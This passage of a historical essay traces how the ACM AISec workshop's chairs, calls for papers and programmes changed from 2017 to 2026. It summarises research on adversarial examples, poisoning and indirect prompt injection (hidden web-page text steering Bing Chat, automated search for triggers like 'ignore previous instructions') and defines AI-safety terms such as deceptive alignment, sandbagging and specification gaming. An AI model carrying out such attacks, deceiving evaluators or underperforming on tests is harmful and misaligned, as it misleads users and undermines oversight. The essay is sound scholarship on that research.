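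AISec therefore drew its chairs from a fairly small circle of researchers who already reviewed and wrote papers together. They shared many of the same interests, which makes it harder to tell one chair's influence from another's.

### What the 2017 call changed

The 2017 call is the only full one available for these six years. The chairs dropped most of the previous year's special topic on massive scale, including high-throughput abuse detection and well-resourced adversaries. They moved big data analytics back to the list of applications and replaced "authorship identification" with the broader "data anonymization/de-anonymization". These are the first known cuts to the call's topics, which had only grown in number since 2011.

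The chairs also added security in social networks and user authentication to the call. Both topics match Freeman's work at LinkedIn, and user authentication also matches the paper on logins that Freeman wrote with Biggio. But Biggio's arrival did not visibly change how the chairs described adversarial learning, Biggio's best-known subject. It had been in the call for six years and still headed the six theoretical topics, which were identical to those of 2016.

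The workshop also added five-minute "lightning round" talks on unfinished work or open questions. Authors could propose a talk in 200 words or less, and the committee could invite authors whose papers it had rejected but found interesting to give one.

The 2017 chairs went back to older wording in their introduction. Their sentence about adversaries who "mislead or evade intelligent machines" is close to one in the 2014 call, and they dropped the 2016 chairs' phrase "secure learning". Afroz and colleagues reused most of the 2017 introduction in their 2019 summary, and AISec was still using it in 2024.

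### Dating the later changes

The full calls for 2018 to 2023 are missing, so the dates of some changes are only approximate.

| Change | Latest known text without it | Earliest known text with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors must submit anonymously | 2014 (the 2016 text is silent) | 2017 |
| A sentence on deep learning in the introduction | 2017 | 2019 |
| "Security of deep learning systems" as a topic | 2017 | 2024 |
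| "Model confidentiality" as a topic | 2017 | 2024 |

In 2014 the organisers wrote that submissions "need not be anonymized", but in 2017 they required anonymity, which is meant to stop reviewers from favouring well-known authors. ACM's copy of the 2016 call doesn't include the submission rules, so the change could have come in 2015, 2016 or 2017. Biggio and Miller were new chairs in 2017 and Freeman in 2016, but Arunesh Sinha was a chair in all three years and could just as easily have proposed the change.

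The sentence on deep learning first appeared in 2018 or 2019. It describes deep learning as a technique "whose security properties are difficult to reason about directly" and whose spread makes the workshop's research more important. It appears in the 2019 summary and in Help Net Security's announcement, *ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISEC) 2019* (2019), which probably drew on the workshop's own text.

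ACM SIGSAC, the ACM group behind CCS, published a description of AISec for CCS 2018 that does not mention deep learning. This is only weak evidence that the sentence was new in 2019, because the description repeats text from the 2016 call and does not reflect the 2017 one. CCS had advertised AISec with out-of-date text before.

If the sentence was new in 2019, Carlini is the obvious candidate to have written it, because he was the only new chair that year and the chair who worked most directly on attacking neural networks. But Biggio had been attacking them too, and by 2019 almost anyone in the field might have written it.

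"Security of deep learning systems" may have joined the list of topics at the same time as the sentence, since both express the same concern. "Model confidentiality" means keeping a model's inner workings secret from people who use or host it. That topic is harder to date. It fits Tramèr's research on stealing models and Yizheng Chen's on detecting such theft, but it could have entered the call before either became a chair. The subject was not new to the field, since the NeurIPS workshop had listed "model stealing" as a topic in 2017.

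### Whether the programme or the call moved first

For deep learning, the programme moved first. dblp's *10th AISec@CCS 2017* (2017) shows that the first session of papers that year was called "Deep Learning", although the term appears nowhere in the 2017 call. The session had four papers:

- Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. Their approach was to include the detector in what the attack optimises.
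- Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues attacked neural networks without seeing inside them or training a substitute, by estimating gradients from the networks' answers.
- Luis Muñoz-González, Biggio, Demontis, Roli and others extended poisoning to deep learning. The method of 2012 relied on the mathematics of SVMs, so they instead computed the gradient by tracing the training process backwards.
- Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed defences against adversarial examples.

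A later session had two papers on defending against poisoning. One, on linear regression, seems to have won the best paper award. Its co-author Alina Oprea lists an AISec 2017 award in a biography for AISec, and she had no other paper in that year's programme.

Biggio, then a chair, and Carlini and Demontis, both future chairs, had papers in the deep learning session. Carlini and Demontis were therefore already presenting deep learning work at AISec before they became chairs in 2019 and 2020, which may be part of why they were chosen.

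The share of papers in sessions on attacks and defences did not keep rising, however:

| Year | Full papers | Papers in sessions on attacks and defences |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10 | 3 |
| 2017 | 11 | 6 |
| 2018 | 9 | 3 |
| 2020 | 11 | 4 |
| 2021 | 17 | 5 |

These figures leave out some relevant papers because they depend on how the chairs grouped the programme. In 2020, for example, three papers in other sessions dealt with evading malware detectors or with backdoors. Still, most sessions in 2018 and 2021 were about using AI for security, and this work now often used deep learning too. One 2018 paper used neural networks to spot malicious web certificates. The number of submissions also barely changed, from 38 in 2016 to 40 in 2019. Afroz, Biggio and colleagues (2019) reported in *Proceedings of the 12th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* that they accepted ten of the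 40.

It is unclear whether the papers on model confidentiality came before the topic entered the call for papers or in response to it. The 2020 programme included a paper by Alexander Schlögl and Rainer Böhme with "model confidentiality" in its title. They split a neural network so that its secret parts run inside protected hardware on the user's machine. dblp's *14th AISec@CCS 2021* (2021) lists Yizheng Chen's paper on detecting attempts to copy a model.

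Privacy became more prominent around the same time. In 2021 the session on privacy-preserving machine learning came last and had two papers. In the 2022 volume, edited by Demontis and colleagues, it came first and opened with three papers on membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data helped train a model (dblp, *15th AISec@CCS 2022*, 2022). This fits Tramèr's arrival that year, but the chairs could only choose from the papers submitted, and privacy had been among the workshop's topics for years.

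## 2023 to 2026: language models, agents and AI safety enter the call

### The chairs and their employers

Maura Pintor, the third chair in a row from Cagliari, served from 2023 to 2025. She mainly studies how to test whether a model can withstand attack. Such tests can mislead, because a weak or badly run attack makes a vulnerable model look safe.

Matthew Jagielski reviewed for AISec in 2023 and was a chair in 2024 and 2025. Jagielski has worked on poisoning, on copying models by querying them, and on what models memorise from their training data. Jagielski also had older links to the workshop through Battista Biggio and Alina Oprea, Jagielski's doctoral adviser, who gave a keynote at AISec 2024. The three had written *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), on poisoning regression models, with others.

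Ruoxi Jia, who joined in 2025, is known for work on data valuation, which measures how much each training example contributes to a model. Jia had been a professor at Virginia Tech for several years, but no AISec source confirms that Jia was still there in 2025.

The 2026 chairs, whose names are unconfirmed, made the largest known revision of the call for papers.

Two of the three chairs in 2024 probably worked for Google. ACM's record of that year's proceedings, *AISec '24* (2024), lists only two employers for the three chairs, the University of Cagliari and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Earlier chairs had also worked at technology companies, David Freeman at LinkedIn and Brad Miller at Google.

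Five of the 11 keynote speakers from 2023 to 2026 worked at companies that develop large AI models: Mikel Rodriguez of Google DeepMind, Giovanni Cherubin and Boris Köpf of Microsoft, Katherine Lee of OpenAI, and Eugene Bagdasarian, who was at both Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Another speaker, Nicole Nichols, worked at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### Language models reach the programme

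In 2023 the reviewers gave the best paper award to *Not what you've signed up for*, by Sahar Abdelnabi, Kai Greshake and four co-authors. The paper is about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker. In the indirect version that Abdelnabi and colleagues studied, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page or an email that someone's AI assistant will read, and so never needs direct access to the model. The assistant receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to coax users into revealing their names.

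Judging by the titles in ACM's programme, only this one of that year's 21 papers was about language models, but two of the three keynote speakers discussed them. Rodriguez spoke about the new risks from AI assistants that can use tools, plan and remember. Mario Fritz, a co-author of the winning paper, spoke about the security of language models and the applications built on them.

The 2023 call for papers is missing, so it is unclear whether the chairs had already added language models. The earliest known mention is from 2024, when AISec listed two topics on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. One was "AI Misuse", with automated hacking by language models, misinformation and deepfakes as examples. The other was "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI".

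Neither topic describes the 2023 paper very well. In misuse, someone uses a model to harm other people, while in indirect prompt injection the model's own user is usually the victim. In fact the term "prompt injection" does not appear in the call for 2024, 2025 or 2026. Authors submitted papers on it anyway, presumably under "adversarial learning" or "security of deep learning systems":

| Year | Full papers | On language models, by title | On prompt injection, by title |
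|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| 2026 | 39 | Unknown | At least 1 |

Dario Pasquini, Martin Strohmeier and Carmela Troncoso wrote *Neural Exec*, the 2024 paper on prompt injection. Earlier attackers had written trigger phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" by hand. Pasquini and colleagues used a program to search for triggers instead. Biggio and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 2012 and 2013, when they turned poisoning and evasion into optimisation problems.

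Two of the three papers in 2025 also built on older AISec subjects. Zedian Shao and colleagues combined prompt injection with poisoning: they corrupted the data used to align a model (to train it to behave as its developers want), which made it easier to attack later. Sizhe Chen and colleagues, including former chair Nicholas Carlini, defended a model by adding a few specially trained tokens to its input. (Tokens are the small units in which language models process text.)

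So prompt injection was in the programme before any known call covered language models, much as deep learning had its own session in 2017 without appearing in that year's call. The 2023 call is missing, which weakens the comparison a little. But even if it mentioned language models, that would hardly explain the winning paper, because Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues first posted it online in February 2023.

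In their introduction to the 2024 proceedings, the chairs welcomed readers to the "16th" workshop, although it was the 17th and their next sentence mentioned its 17 consecutive years at CCS. They had probably copied the text from the year before. Their examples of AISec research were learning in games, privacy, malware, spam and intrusion detection, and did not include language models.

### Agents in the 2025 call

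The only new topic in AISec's 2025 call was "Securing AI agents". An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as browsing the web, running code or sending email. A successful prompt injection is therefore more dangerous against an agent than against a chatbot that can only reply.

The chairs dropped one topic, on methods for generating training and test sets, and kept the rest. They put the new topic at the end of the group on security applications, where it fits rather badly because most of the group is about using AI to detect spam, malware and other threats. The topics on misuse and generative AI also came at the end of a list in the 2024 call. The chairs seem to have updated these calls by adding lines to an old text, as their predecessors had usually done.

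Two of the three keynotes in 2025 were about agents, although none of the 24 papers had "agent" in its title. Nichols presented a plan for securing agents, written by a group that Schmidt Sciences, RAND and Palo Alto Networks had convened. Bagdasarian argued that the right controls depend on the task, since booking a trip and answering an email require different information. In Bagdasarian's design, a language model uses the trusted context to determine which tools and data the agent needs, and a separate program restricts the agent to those.

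Workshop chairs normally invite the keynote speakers but can choose papers only from the submissions, so the keynotes are better evidence of what the chairs cared about. In both 2023 and 2025, the keynotes covered a new subject more heavily than the papers did.

### The 2026 call

The call listed 29 topics in both 2024 and 2025. The 2026 chairs raised the number to 35, but also cut or merged many of the old ones.

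| Change from 2025 to 2026 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Removed | Learning in games; botnet detection; big data analytics for security; user authentication; security in social networks; anomalous behaviour detection |
| Merged | Spam detection and phishing detection |
| Broadened | "Security of deep learning systems" became "Security of AI/ML-systems" |
| Added to the older groups | Security and privacy on the web; cyber-threat intelligence; security and privacy in data markets; safe and usable applications of AI; human factors |
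| Added as a new group | "AI Safety and Trustworthiness", with ten topics |

Broader topics may still cover some of the removed ones. For example, botnet detection could come under network intrusion, and social networks under the web. The call also no longer lists agents or the safety and ethics of generative AI as separate topics, but the new group covers both.

Among the removed topics, learning in games had matched the interests of Christos Dimitrakakis, an earlier chair, and user authentication and social networks had matched those of Freeman, another earlier chair. All three topics stayed in the call for years after their terms as chair, which suggests that a chair's additions could last a long time simply because nobody revised the call. Even in 2026, the chairs kept CAPTCHAs and access control, both of which had been in the 2011 call.

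The new group includes several terms from research on AI safety:

- Specification gaming: a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its developers did not intend, such as passing a test by tampering with it.
- Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult, or too plentiful, for them to check directly.
- Dangerous capability evaluations: tests of whether a model could do serious harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone build a weapon.
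- Deceptive alignment: a model behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will help it pursue different goals later.
- Sandbagging: a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.
- Multi-agent coordination risks: dangers that arise when several AI systems work together or compete.
- Containment and guardrails: limits on what an autonomous agent can reach or do.

The other topics are red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), truthfulness, risks to society as a whole, and ethics.

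Some of these ideas are quite different from AISec's older topics, nearly all of which assume a human attacker who might send spam, poison a dataset or steal a model. In deceptive alignment and sandbagging, the possible adversary is the model. Other ideas are closer to the workshop's usual work. Red-teaming, for instance, resembles the attacks on learning systems that the Berkeley group had been studying since 2006.

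It is unclear who added the new group of topics. Jagielski's background at an AI company is weak evidence, because Jagielski's best-known research is on privacy and poisoning, and AI safety was already a prominent subject by 2026. Jia's speciality, valuing training data, is a closer match for "security and privacy in data markets", because the topic is narrow and anyone who buys or sells training data needs a way to value it. This would be good evidence of personal influence if Jia was still a chair, but that is unconfirmed.

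The chairs also rewrote the introduction, much of which dated from 2017 or earlier. They described uses of AI in security as "ubiquitous", replacing the 2025 text's reference to a dramatic increase. They kept the sentence on deep learning but used language models as its example, and added a warning that attackers can extract sensitive data from trained models.

### New rules and a divided day

In 2026, AISec invited benchmark papers for the first time, alongside research, position and systematization papers. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems or methods. Each benchmark paper had to include a working link to the benchmark at submission, or the chairs would reject it. For other papers, sharing code or data was encouraged but optional.

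The second new rule required all authors to declare whether they had used generative AI, and how much, in a paragraph that did not count towards the page limit. They could still use it to write code, generate data or help with the text, within ACM's policies. Reviewers had to declare their use as well, and the chairs warned them that giving an AI tool any part of a submission might breach confidentiality.

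The chairs also made clear that no paper of any type could overlap substantially with work published or under review elsewhere. In 2024 and 2025 the call had stated this only for position papers. In 2014 the workshop had tried nearly the opposite policy, letting authors present work they had published that year.

The 2026 workshop spent the morning on AI for security and privacy, and the afternoon on the security and privacy of AI. Each half had a keynote, four ten-minute talks and a poster session for all of its papers, with 15 posters in the morning and 24 in the afternoon. Blaine Nelson and colleagues had described the workshop's scope in much the same two parts in 2013, but the programmes from 2023 to 2025 were divided into narrower sessions, such as "Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning" and "System Security".

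### How much of the 2026 programme was about AI safety

The number of 2026 papers that belong under the AI safety heading is unconfirmed. The programme had no separate safety session, so the number can't be worked out from the split between 15 and 24 papers.

The two award-winning papers and two runners-up are a small sample of the workshop's papers. In one winning paper, Pasquini and two co-authors used prompt injection as a defence. When an attacker uses a language model to break into a system, the system's replies contain hidden instructions that disrupt the attacker's model. The other winner, by Kobe Sauwens and colleagues, examined data leaks in guardrails and in tools that automate jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety rules.

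Both runners-up were benchmarks for agents. *ScopeBench*, by Shane Caldwell and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode, tests whether agents under pressure to reach a goal stay within the agreed limits of a security exercise. *Trojan Hippo Bench*, by Debeshee Das and colleagues, including former chair Florian Tramèr, covers attacks that persist in an agent's memory.

*ScopeBench* is the closest of the four to the new safety topics, since the agent might break the rules without an attacker causing it to. Sauwens's paper also fits, under guardrails or red-teaming. None of the four titles mentions deceptive alignment, sandbagging or scalable oversight. But award-winning papers are not a representative sample, and some of the other 35 may cover these subjects.

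In the 2026 keynotes, Alexandra Dmitrienko of the University of Duisburg-Essen described how altering a few critical components of a model can undo its safety training, and Köpf proposed controlling agents by labelling data according to how confidential and how trustworthy it is. The system tracks the labels as the agent works and applies fixed rules about where the data may go and what it may influence. It could then stop an agent from acting on an untrusted web page, even if a prompt injection in the page fooled the model.

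### The program committee

The program committee grew almost fivefold between 2017 and 2026, with most of the growth in one year. Cagliari's share of the committee shrank, even though Pintor was a chair for much of this time.

| Year | Reviewers | From Cagliari | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| 2023 | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 2024 | 122 | 9 | 7% |
| 2025 | 124 | 4 | 3% |
| 2026 | 142 | 4 | 3% |

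The committee probably doubled in 2024 because there were more papers to review. Authors submitted 72 that year, up from 40 in 2019, and the committee accepted 18. From 2024 on, the organisers also thanked people who had contacted them offering to help review, so not all reviewers came through the chairs' own contacts.

By 2026 Microsoft, Imperial College London and CISPA, a German research centre for information security, each had eight reviewers, twice as many as Cagliari. ETH Zurich, where Tramèr works, had five. In both 2023 and 2026, about a fifth of the reviewers had a company affiliation, so the committee did not shift towards industry as it grew.

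To recognise good reviewing, the chairs published lists of "top reviewers", with 42 names in 2024 and 56 in 2025. In 2026 they created several distinctions for reviewers and released the code that calculated who had earned them.

### Chairs and reviewers as authors

Chairs sometimes publish at the workshop they are running. In 2023 Pintor published *Raze to the Ground* with Biggio and four others. The paper describes an attack that alters the HTML of phishing pages to evade detection, using few queries to the detector. No serving chair had a paper in 2024 or 2025, nor did anyone else from Cagliari. Former chairs continued to contribute, including Yuval Elovici in 2023, Benjamin Rubinstein in 2024 and Carlini in 2025.

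Reviewers also publish at AISec, and some have won the best paper award in years when reviewers chose the winner. Abdelnabi was on the committee when she won in 2023. Mauro Conti and Giovanni Apruzzese were on it in 2025, when they and four co-authors won for a paper on detecting phishing emails.

AISec's calls for 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not include a rule on conflicts of interest, but ACM has a general policy on conflicts in peer review. HotCRP, the submission software AISec used in all three years, can also keep reviewers away from papers by their colleagues and co-authors. How the chairs handled Pintor's paper in 2023 is unknown.
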